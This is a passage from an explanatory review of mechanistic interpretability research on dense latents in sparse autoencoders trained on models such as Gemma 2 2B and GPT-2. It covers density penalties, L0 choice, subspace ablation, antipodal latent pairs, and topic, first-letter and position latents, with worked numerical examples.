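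To find out whether the new SAEs were easier to interpret, Smith and colleagues also changed how they averaged interpretability scores. The usual average counts every latent equally, so a few dozen dense latents among 131,000 hardly affect it. But anyone who looks at the latents active on an ordinary sentence will keep running into the dense ones. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent's score $s_i$ by its density:

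$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

They argue for it with the extreme case of an SAE in which nearly all latents detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens and the few others reconstruct the entire activation. Suppose 99,000 token-pair latents score 0.9 and each fires on one token in ten thousand, while 1,000 reconstruction latents score 0 and each fires on half of all tokens. The plain average score is 0.89, and the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.02.

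On the real SAEs, the plain averages showed no clear pattern. By the weighted average, the SAEs with the new penalty tended to do better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs had the best scores at low L0. Scores for most types fell as L0 rose, but those for the new SAEs began to rise again at high L0, and Smith and colleagues couldn't explain why.

The best argument for calling dense latents artefacts is probably that a modest change to the loss removes them, while the SAE loses little accuracy and may become easier to interpret. If dense latents carried something that an SAE could not express in any other way, removing them should have reduced its accuracy more.

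However, reconstruction may also have barely worsened because the penalty removed the dense latents but left the structure they covered in place. An SAE that reconstructs activations almost as well as before must still be rebuilding most of what the dense latents rebuilt, using other latents. Smith and colleagues suggest that the penalty may merely split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, and that the same could be happening in Gated SAEs. The Gated SAEs' bulge between 1% and 10% is what one would expect from such splitting.

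A reader made a sharper version of this objection in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes the penalty. Dense latents might be the basis directions of a subspace that the model does use on most tokens. Splitting them up would then take the SAE further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improved. Suppose a model keeps one running measure of how far it is through a document. A frequency penalty could replace a single latent for this measure with several narrower ones, such as "late in a news article" and "late in a computer program". These would be easier to label than the original latent, but none would match the quantity in the model.

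The reader also asked why the spread of densities should matter. The ordinary sparsity loss at least has a rationale, since it relates to how briefly one can describe the activations. One author agreed that something pathological of this kind was quite plausible. Another defended the penalty as a training trick, which doesn't need a principled basis as long as the evaluation measures the right thing. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing. That doubt is reasonable because such scores only weakly track what a latent represents, so the gain in weighted scores is poor evidence that the penalty removed artefacts.

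### How a wrong L0 mixes features

The training method can also distort a latent that it didn't create. Anyone training an SAE has to choose its L0, directly or through the size of the sparsity penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that most SAEs fall below it, whereas researchers have usually treated it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

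Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes mainly from artificial data whose true features they know. The simplest case has five features at right angles to one another, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One of the five tends to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the feature they tend to occur with. When that feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents came to include a negative amount of it.

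A small calculation shows why a tight limit on active latents encourages this. Suppose feature A points along $(1, 0)$ and feature B along $(0, 1)$. Half the tokens with A also have B, so their activations are $(1, 1)$, and the other half are $(1, 0)$. If the SAE can use only one latent per token, a correct latent for A leaves a squared error of 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, or 0.5 on average. A latent that points along $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves errors of 0.04 and 0.36, or 0.2 on average. Training to reduce reconstruction error will therefore favor the mixed latent, even though it matches neither feature.

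In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features held to the same L0. An L0 that was too low affected every latent, and those for the most frequent features were affected most. An L0 that was too high also produced mixtures of features, although many latents remained correct.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for indirect signs of mixing. Most latents should be unrelated to a given activation, so their directions should barely overlap with it. Mixed latents overlap with many activations because they contain pieces of many features. In one common type of SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. Simple classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at roughly that L0.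 Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

The frequent features in the larger test were real, and the most frequent was active on about a third of inputs, so the test doesn't show that a wrong L0 creates dense latents when there are no dense features. It does suggest that a dense latent may match a real dense feature only roughly, with pieces of other features mixed in. Such a latent could be hard to label even if the feature itself had a simple meaning. Having few dense latents also isn't a sign of a good SAE, because lowering L0 easily removes them but makes the remaining latents worse once L0 is below the correct value.

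### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested the artefact view from the other side, by changing the activations. They worked with layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a TopK SAE on the layer's activations over a billion tokens of web text.
2. They took its dense latents and found the subspace that these span, which contains every point one can reach by adding up their directions in any amounts.
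3. They removed that subspace from every activation.
4. They trained a new SAE on what was left and measured the density of its latents.
5. As a control, they took an equal number of latents that weren't dense, removed the subspace spanned by those instead, and trained a third SAE.

If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the third step replaces each activation $x$ with

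$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x$$

This ablates many directions at once. The new SAE's training data has no variation within the removed subspace, so the SAE can learn nothing about it.

Sun and colleagues did this for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. In every version, the number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps, and longer training didn't remove them.

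This result rules out one kind of artefact, in which SAE training always turns a few latents into general-purpose filler, whatever the data. If that happened, the new SAE would have produced filler in the remaining directions too, and it didn't. So dense latents appear because of something in these particular activations.

The experiment is compatible with DeepMind's result. An SAE learns dense latents when the activations contain a dense subspace and the loss has no extra penalty for density. Taking away either condition removes them. Being able to remove them by changing the loss therefore doesn't mean that training created the dense subspace.

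A weakness of the control is that it matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variance. A workshop abstract, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reports that dense latents align with the directions in which activations vary most. Sun and colleagues found this only partly true, since one pair of latents covers most of the top direction and the others have little to do with the top five. Even so, the dense subspace probably held much more variance than the control's. A better control would remove the same amount of variance through sparse latents, to test whether this particular subspace matters or only the amount of variance lost.

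The result also comes from one layer of one model. The last two layers of Gemma 2 2B have more dense latents than the middle ones, and their dense subspace spans largely different directions, so the same procedure could give a different result at layer 12. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated it on another layer or model.

### Why dense latents come in pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score:

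$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cdot\cos\!\left(d_i, d_j\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction that detects latent $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction it writes. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Suppose two latents have detecting directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$, whose cosine is −0.96, and writing directions $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.96, 0.28)$, whose cosine is also −0.96. The product of the two cosines is 0.92, so both latents score 0.92 if no other latent gives a higher product.

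Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, because their cosines would both be positive. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that only opposites scored high. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

Pairing is easy to explain as a product of the training method. Latent values can't be negative, so a latent can only push the reconstruction one way along its direction. A quantity that varies both ways around a typical value needs a second latent to push the other way. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that an optimal dictionary needs at most two latents for a single quantity, even if the quantity has a cluster of unusually high values. If it needs two, they are exact opposites.

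The constant offset that an SAE adds to every reconstruction explains why. Suppose a quantity takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4 on five tokens. The latents must make up the distance between each value and the offset, and the penalty grows with the total distance. That total is smallest when the offset is the median, 0, which gives 8, compared with 8.4 for the mean, 0.4. One latent then fires on the tokens with 1 and 4, and its partner fires on those with −1 and −2. No more than half of any set of values can lie on one side of its median, so neither latent can fire on more than half of all tokens. That fits the densities of 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues describe. If a quantity is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, and a single latent is enough.

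Dorrell's proof covers the older penalty on the sum of latent values and assumes an ideal encoder, so it doesn't strictly apply to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. But Dorrell also cites supporting experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which the pairs disappear when latents can take negative values. On this account, the density comes from the model's activations, and the SAE splits each underlying quantity at its median into a pair of latents. Eighty dense latents might then correspond to only about forty quantities in the model.

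The two directions along a line can also represent separate features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found such opposite pairs in a toy model whose features were known, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. The model had packed each pair into one dimension, as superposition predicts. One SAE learned a single latent for each pair. A comparison that ignored sign counted both features as recovered, although the latent fired on every example of one and on none of the other.

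An antipodal pair of dense latents could therefore be two halves of one quantity or two different features that share a line. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that paired latents never fire together. This doesn't distinguish the two cases, since an activation that scores high on one of two opposite detecting directions scores low on the other, so the latents would rarely fire together in either case. The pair should share a label if they are halves of one quantity, such as "early" and "late" for position, but each latent needs its own label if they are different features.

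### The same subspace, different latents

SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different dictionaries. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense latents span much the same subspace from one seed to another, but that the individual latents differ. The stable subspace is further evidence that the activations contain something dense, but because the individual latents vary with the seed, a given latent may not correspond to a unit in the model.

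Sparsity is what normally ties a latent to a particular direction, and it stops doing so for quantities that are always in use. Suppose a model has two dense quantities, one along each axis of a plane, and that their values on some token are 3 and 1. An SAE with latents along the axes needs two active latents to rebuild the point $(3, 1)$. So does an SAE whose directions are rotated to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$:

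$$3\,(0.8, 0.6) + 1\,(0.6, -0.8) = (3, 1)$$

Both reconstructions are perfect and have the same L0, so the loss does not favor the correct directions. It does favor them when the quantities are sparse, because some tokens then have only one quantity. A token with only the first quantity, at $(3, 0)$, needs one latent if the latents lie along the axes but two if they are rotated. The more often both quantities are present, the fewer tokens distinguish the two versions.

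Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the model's true dense directions without lining up with any of them. Someone labeling latents one at a time could then be looking at a blend of two simple quantities, and the blend could change with each retraining. It would be better to study the whole subspace the latents span, or to look within it for directions that predict something specific. Failure to label a particular dense latent is weak evidence that the subspace contains nothing meaningful.

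The abstract also reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's offset vector. Sun and colleagues found a group of such latents too. Some dense latents may therefore correct the offset on tokens where it is too large or too small. These latents would reflect real variation in the activations, but the SAE's offset would determine which latents are needed to describe it.

### What the subspace might contain

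A dense subspace doesn't have to contain any dense features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their dense latents are noisy sums of many sparse features, and say that telling these latents apart from true dense features is an open problem.

The removal experiment by Sun and colleagues can't show whether the model itself has dense features. Suppose a thousand sparse features each fire on one token in two thousand, and all have a small component along a common direction. If they fire independently, at least one of them is active on about 39% of tokens, so activations often vary along that direction. An SAE too small to have a latent for each feature could reduce its error by learning one dense latent for the shared component. Removing the common direction would then prevent a new SAE from learning that latent again, while removing unrelated sparse directions wouldn't. Sun and colleagues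 would therefore see the pattern they reported even if, as in this example, no single feature were dense.

A larger dictionary should help, because it would have room to represent the thousand features separately. Sun and colleagues still found dense latents after doubling the dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768, but a factor of two may not be enough. Examining what replaces the dense latents under the frequency penalty could be a better test. If the replacements point in many different directions and fire on recognisably different things, the original latent was probably a sum of separate features. If they all point in nearly the same direction, the penalty has probably split a single dense quantity, as the reader of the DeepMind post feared.

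The removal experiment also can't show that the model uses the subspace. Sun and colleagues trained new SAEs on the altered activations, but in this experiment they didn't run the model on those activations to see whether its predictions changed. A subspace can be dense, persist across seeds and produce the same kind of latents every time, and still be a by-product. Ablation and steering can test whether the model uses it, and Sun and colleagues applied them to some of their dense latents.

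## What have explained dense latents turned out to do?

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using public SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each of the model's 26 layers. Two of the classes concern the model's own processing: latents that track position, and latents in a part of activation space that has almost no direct effect on the next token. The other four have more to do with the words of the text. Sun and colleagues found their members with automated tests:

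| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful-word latents | How well a token's being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts that the latent fires | AUC above 0.75 |
| Context-binding latents | How often steering moves the model's text towards the intended topic | Over 75% of changes |
| First-letter latents | How many of the 100 tokens the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | At least 90% |
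| Principal-component latents | Cosine between the latent's direction and the direction in which activations vary most | Above 0.75 |

They chose the cut-offs for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed more than one test, they put it in the class whose test they trusted most. Of these four tests, they trusted the one for first letters most and the one for the principal component least.

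The function of dense latents changes with depth. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces that dense latents span in each pair of layers. An angle of 0° means that two subspaces coincide, and 90° means that they are orthogonal. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Randomly chosen latents that aren't dense gave angles near 90° for every pair of layers. Some stability is expected because all the layers share the residual stream, so the two shifts are more interesting. They roughly match a change from latents that respond to individual tokens and their position, to latents that follow topics, and then to latents that affect the output.

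### Meaningful words

Sun and colleagues ran the model on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a part-of-speech tag on every word. Most single parts of speech, such as verbs, were poor predictors of when dense latents fired. A broad category of "meaningful words", which combines nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

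AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. When both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no, as here, it is the average of the share of correct predictions on tokens where the latent fires and the share on tokens where it does not. Suppose a latent fires on 400 of 1,000 tokens, and 340 of them (85%) are meaningful words. Of the 600 tokens on which it does not fire, 450 (75%) are not meaningful words. The AUC is then 0.8.

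Even a label this broad arguably explains something. In the example, the uncertainty about whether the latent fires on a given token is 0.97 bits. Knowing whether the token is a meaningful word reduces it to 0.70 bits, so the label accounts for just over a quarter of the uncertainty. A perfect label for a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand would account for all of its uncertainty, but that is only 0.0015 bits. By this measure, the rough label explains about 180 times as much about the average token as the perfect one. But someone who sees the dense latent fire learns only that the token probably belongs to a category that covers half the text.

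A broad label also has many plausible alternatives. Meaningful words tend to be longer, rarer and harder to predict than words like "the" and "of", so a latent that tracked any of these properties would also score well. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in SAE latents generally. Categories with only a few word forms had compact groups of latents, but such a group could consist of a separate latent for each form, with none for the category itself.

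One of Sun and colleagues' examples doesn't fit the label very well. In layer 2, one latent of an antipodal pair fires on words that carry a lot of meaning, while its partner fires on function words and proper nouns. If the pair measured how meaningful a word is, proper nouns should activate the first latent. The direction probably tracks something that overlaps with meaningfulness, but nobody has identified it.

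Meaningful-word latents carry information about the text, so they pass the first of the four tests. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. If the model does use it, these latents would be ordinary descriptive representations of an unusually common property.

A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a similar finding from a different method. It examines the ten densest features of a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the computation of the company's Haiku model. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, though they had often assumed that such features were noise. The densest feature responds to content words. Others respond to newlines, commas, places where a sentence or clause might end, and places where a sentence is unlikely to end.

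The transcoder features didn't form antipodal pairs. Those for content words, newlines and commas pointed in fairly similar directions, with cosines of about 0.5. The two closest to opposite in meaning, for likely and unlikely sentence endings, had a cosine of only −0.14. Anthropic explains that an SAE latent describes a state while a transcoder feature describes a transformation, so opposite latents needn't correspond to opposite transformations. This fits the view that antipodal pairs come from how SAEs describe a line.

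The researchers were surprised that the transcoder, with 30 million features available, hadn't split "content word" into thousands of narrower features. They therefore suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. The note is informal, though, and they present their interpretations as best attempts.

### Context-binding latents

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active for long runs of tokens, and position doesn't explain the runs. An antipodal pair often switches which latent is active when the topic changes. In one article, a latent in layer 12 fires on facts about a casino, and its partner fires on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same latent fires on healthcare, and its partner fires on a press conference.

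Sun and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain the first of these latents from five examples at a time. Gemini gave specific explanations, such as references to a particular series of novels, when the examples came from one document, and vague ones, such as lists of related items, when they came from different documents.

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with each pair:

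1. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of web text, ending after a line break.
2. They collected the phrases in that text on which each latent had fired for at least five tokens in a row.
3. They let the model continue the text without steering.
4. They had it continue again while steering towards one latent, and then towards the other. To steer, they removed the subspace spanned by the pair and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text.
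5. They showed Gemini each continuation and the two sets of phrases, and asked which set it resembled more, or whether the answer was unclear.

A steered continuation may match the intended topic only because the model would have written about it anyway. Sun and colleagues therefore counted only flips, cases in which steering changed the verdict, and measured how many went in the intended direction. If steering merely disturbed the text, about half should go that way. Among pairs with at least 40 flips, several in the middle layers had more than three quarters go in the intended direction. With 40 coin tosses, a result that lopsided in the chosen direction would occur about once in 3,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

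They then repeated the judging with phrases on which the same latents had fired in other documents. For the 11 best pairs, Gemini judged 53% to 80% of continuations unclear with these phrases, compared with 2.4% to 5.1% when the phrases came from the same document.

Sun and colleagues suggest that each pair might act as a register, which in a computer is a small store whose contents depend on what the program is doing. One side of the pair would stand for the casino in one document and healthcare in another, and the model would keep track of which topic it had assigned to which side. Alternatively, each latent might have one general meaning that is too abstract for people or Gemini to name easily. Sun and colleagues lean towards the register explanation but say they can't rule out the other.

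The steering results are weaker evidence for the register than they may seem. Suppose one side of the layer 12 pair means "the subject of the article" and the other means "the event that prompted it". Steering towards "subject" in the casino article would produce facts about the casino, as a register would. The continuation would also look nothing like the passages on healthcare or the press conference, so a judge who compared topics would call it unclear. The rise in unclear verdicts rules out a general property that is easy to see in a handful of examples, but not a subtle one. A useful control would be to run the same test on a latent with a known but abstract meaning, to see how often the judge recognises it across documents.

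Seven of the ten vague explanations that Gemini gave for the layer 12 latent from mixed documents mention something "specific", such as a named entity or a particular programme. That could be a real property of the passages, or what a language model writes when it can't find a pattern.

A more deflationary reading, which Sun and colleagues don't discuss for this class, is that the latents are projections of a richer description of the topic. Suppose the model represents topics as points in a plane, with casino facts at $(2, 1)$, the search for a buyer at $(-1, 2)$, healthcare at $(1, -2)$ and the press conference at $(-2, -1)$. A pair of latents along the horizontal axis would capture only the first coordinates, which are 2, −1, 1 and −2. The active latent would change within both articles, and steering along the axis would favour the casino over the buyer in one and healthcare over the press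 conference in the other. This would happen even though the model had neither a register nor a general property with its own direction.

Independent evidence suggests that activations contain a lot of slowly changing information of this kind. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. They also showed that ordinary SAEs implicitly treat latents on neighbouring tokens as independent, so they have no special way to describe a topic that lasts for a paragraph. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale. Its most persistent features respond to coherent subjects, and the selected examples have clear labels, such as the terms of software licences. A latent that stays active for many tokens can therefore still have a clear label, and a different dictionary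 might replace a context-binding pair with several topic latents with fixed meanings.

One could compare the three readings using many documents about casinos. If the pair is a line through a fixed map of topics, passages about casinos should nearly always be on the same side. If it is a register, the side should vary between documents, depending on how the model assigned the topics. If the side varies but some description of the passages predicts it across documents, that description is the missing general property.

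A register would be a problem for the idea that each feature has one fixed meaning. The label for one side would have to be something like "whichever topic the model has assigned to this side", so nobody could tell what the latent stood for in a document without also finding the assignment. Even a complete catalogue of latents would leave out part of what the model represents. The register would still have a fixed role, much as the word "here" follows a fixed rule but refers to different places.

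*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that context matters for other directions too. It reports the direction that best promotes a given concept in each of several contexts. When a direction from one context was used in another, it kept only 10% to 40% of the alignment that the best direction for the new context had. This is the reverse of a register, since one concept has many directions. But it means that even a direction with a well-established label may do different things in different contexts.

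A register or a general property would carry information about the passage, so neither would be a housekeeping direction. Steering shows that the model's output depends on the direction. It also moves the text towards the particular topic the direction had marked, which is some evidence that the direction passes the third test. The state could also be wrong, for example by marking the casino during a passage about the sale. If the pair is only a line through a map of topics, the representations are the topics themselves, and the pair is at least partly an artefact of the method.

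### First letters of the next token

In the last layer, Sun and colleagues found latents that raise or lower the scores of tokens that share a first letter. They multiplied each latent's writing direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For 114 latents, at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens began with the same character. Of these latents, 21 were dense, or 20% of all the dense latents in that layer. First-letter latents were dense only in the last layer.

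Some dense latents correspond to a single initial letter. A latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Latents for longer prefixes fire much less often. For example, one for "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this pattern to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a general feature among several narrower latents.

These latents are natural candidates for directive representations. They concern the next token, so labels based on the current one would miss what they do. The model almost certainly uses them, since only a final rescaling and the unembedding come after the last layer. Swapping the values of the latents for R and M would change the scores of tokens beginning with those letters accordingly. A latent that promotes R can fail when the next token begins with something else.

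Ward's conditions are harder to meet. Small changes in the latent make small changes in the scores of particular tokens, so its contribution is specific. It is less clear that the latent brings about one outcome in different ways. The latent for R might help to produce "red" after a sentence about a traffic light and "right" after one about directions, but it contributes the same thing in both cases, and the rest of the activation determines which word the model produces. By this stricter standard, the latent is a trigger, like the motoneuron that makes a muscle contract.

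These latents are also active oddly often for instructions to produce a letter. A latent for U is active on 11% of tokens, but far fewer English words begin with U. The seven dense examples that Sun and colleagues list, for R, M, T, D, I, U and C, have densities that add up to 0.99, so on average about one of them is active on each token. Those letters begin well under half of English words. Some of the latents may be making their letter less likely, and others may be making it slightly more likely without making it the most likely letter. "Start the next token with U" is therefore too strong a reading. "U is more likely here than usual", or less likely, would fit better, and that describes the prediction as much as it gives an instruction.

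### The first principal component

Sun and colleagues couldn't readily interpret the antipodal pair of latents that covers most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. The name "principal-component latents" describes only their direction, not what they do. They fit none of the other classes, and changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size neither removed them nor added many more.

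*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces the direction to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions, mostly on a few tokens. Early layers write them, and they cause later layers to attend to those tokens. A few such values can account for most of the variance. If 999 tokens have values of 1 or −1 along a direction and one token has a value of 100, that token contributes about 91% of the total squared size. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the first principal component holds 78% of the variance.

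In new SAEs for that layer, exactly two latents were closely aligned with the component, and they reappeared regardless of the random seed. This matches Sun and colleagues' pair. In several other models, dozens of partly aligned latents combined to rebuild the component. No latent was closely aligned with it, and almost none of the partly aligned ones reappeared with a different seed.

Those partly aligned latents show how ablation can mislead. Suppose the activation is $(6, 0)$ and the SAE rebuilds it from two latents with a value of 5 each:

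$$5\,(0.6, 0.8) + 5\,(0.6, -0.8) = (6, 0)$$

The vertical parts cancel, so removing the first latent leaves $(3, -4)$, which has a large vertical component that the model never produced. In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and two of the Pythia models, removing only the parts of the most important latents that lay outside the principal component did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing those latents entirely. A latent can therefore appear to pass the second test because ablating it disrupts a cancellation inside the SAE.

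The stable pair in Gemma 2 2B is a better candidate for something the model uses. Massive activations explain why its direction has so much variance, but they occur on too few tokens to explain why the pair is dense. We don't yet know what the smaller values on ordinary tokens do, so it is too early to call the pair either a representation or a housekeeping direction.

### How many are still unexplained?

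Sun and colleagues say they explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. That figure depends on their cut-offs and could be too high or too low. A latent with an AUC of 0.76 counts as a meaningful-word latent even if the label leaves most of its firing unexplained. But a latent also counts as unexplained if it follows a simple pattern that none of the tests covers. For example, the earlier abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions latents that fire on numeric data and on topic sentences, and neither became a separate class in the full paper.

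Later work describes another class, frequent latents that are specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for them by measuring how often each latent fires on text in each language and selecting those whose firing is concentrated in one. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies a version of this method to Llama and Gemma models, requiring a latent to fire on at least 10% of the tokens in some language. It concludes that script matters more than linguistic structure, so a latent that seems to stand for Russian may be responding largely to the Cyrillic alphabet.

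These latents also show that density depends on the text. A latent that fires on half of all Russian tokens and nothing else would be dense in a Russian corpus, but its density would be 0.5% in a corpus that is 1% Russian. Sun and colleagues studied latents that are dense on mostly English web text, so some of them might turn out to be language or script latents in a more varied corpus.

Some of the remaining dense latents may be hard to label because different training runs produce a similar subspace but different individual latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among unstable latents generally, though most of these were rare and had little individual effect. Anthropic suggests that the four dense transcoder features it couldn't interpret might also span part of a more interpretable subspace.

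## Do directions that track position represent position?

Every token has a position, so a model that tracks position will carry some signal of it in every activation. As expected, some dense latents follow position. It is harder to say whether the model uses them as a record of position, and that depends partly on how the signal got into the activations.

### How position enters a transformer

A transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models, moves information between tokens with attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can draw on. It scores each of these tokens by taking the dot product of the query and the token's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. None of these steps depends on word order, so without another source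 of position information, a head would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" much alike.

GPT-2 solves this by learning one vector for each position and adding it to the token's own vector. In the notation of *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025), the sum for token $x_t$ at position $t$ is

$$e_t = E(x_t) + p_t$$

where $E(x_t)$ depends only on the token and $p_t$ only on the position. Every activation in GPT-2 therefore starts out with its absolute position built in.

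Gemma 2, Llama and most other recent open models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Suppose the angle is 10° per position. A query at position 50 turns by 500° and a key at position 47 by 470°, a difference of 30°. The difference is also 30° for positions 100 and 97. Position therefore affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens.

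A model with rotary encoding should therefore be blind to absolute position, but it isn't. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced the leak to two sources. One is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If a head's scores depend only on the distance between tokens, through some function $f$, then the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

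$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f(i-j))}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} \exp(f(d))}$$

One source of positional information is the denominator of the attention softmax, which gains a term at each successive position. If all the scores are equal, the second token gives half its attention to the first, and the hundredth gives it 1%. The other source is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is, and in many models that is always the same start-of-text marker. Later heads can use it as a fixed reference point.

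Both sources mainly distinguish the opening of a text from the rest. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much more of the variation in attention they could explain by adding absolute position to the distance between tokens. This gain fell by a factor of about four from the first 5 tokens to the next 7, halved over the following 13, and was small after that. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that its models with a causal mask and no position encoding could learn a bias towards the beginning of a sequence but not towards other places in it.

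A model's vectors can also contain position information that the model doesn't use. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that the vectors of nearby tokens resemble each other more than those of distant tokens, which might allow a model to work out the order. If heads spread their attention widely, this makes sense, because tokens 100 and 101 then average over almost the same text. But the pattern also appeared in randomly initialised models, which haven't learned to use it. So a direction can very easily pass the first of the four tests, that it carries information, when that information is position.

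### Latents that follow position

The input to GPT-2's first layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so researchers can generate every activation an SAE could receive there. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, did this for an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on texts of 128 tokens. They varied the position while holding the token fixed, then did the reverse, and found that almost no latent responded to both. About 50 responded to position. Some of these responded to only one of the first few positions, while each of the others responded to a range of positions.

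Whether such a latent counts as dense depends on the length of the texts. A latent that covers 16 positions fires on 12.5% of tokens in texts of 128 tokens and 1.6% in texts of 1,024.

When Chughtai and Lau ran the SAE on longer texts, latents for early positions began to fire again far beyond the 128th token. A latent for arrows such as "->" fired on the fragment "leep". These errors came from the SAE, which had not been trained on the position vectors of those later tokens. GPT-2's vectors were correct. The fourth test requires misrepresentation in the model's own state, so these errors don't pass it.

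Gao and colleagues examined by hand the densest latents of many SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were the same in every SAE. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text. The other was active on about 35% and grew stronger towards the beginning, excluding the first token. Together they seem to track a single quantity, each covering half of it.

The third, active on about 30% of tokens, was a first-token latent. Its value was roughly 14.7 on the first token and much smaller elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found no pattern in the smaller values and conjecture that they are interference with the first-token direction. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so only 1.6% of tokens are first tokens, and about 95% of this latent's activations must be the small values. If the conjecture is right, the latent simply marks the first token, and nearly all of its density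 is an artefact.

This latent always had an opposite that seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect that the opposite latent cancels the first one's spurious values, and that this is a symptom of imperfect training. Some antipodal pairs may therefore consist of a latent and its correction rather than two halves of a quantity.

Gemma 2 2B isn't given the absolute position of a token at the input, but Sun and colleagues found dense latents that track it. They took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured each activation along the direction of each dense latent. They compared these measurements with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop, as stand-ins for position in the context, the paragraph and the sentence. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if one quantity always rises as the other rises, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there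 is no overall trend. They counted a latent as a position latent if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

A correlation of 0.4 isn't high, since the ranking by distance accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranking of the readings. But the latents that passed stood out clearly from the others, and the examples looked right. Latents that tracked position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and those that tracked position within the whole context appeared throughout the model.

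Sun and colleagues had trouble telling sentence latents from paragraph latents, since a new paragraph nearly always follows a full stop. They suggest that some of these latents may be mixtures of the two. At least one seems to respond to more than position, because it activates at the start of every sentence but especially strongly for topic sentences.

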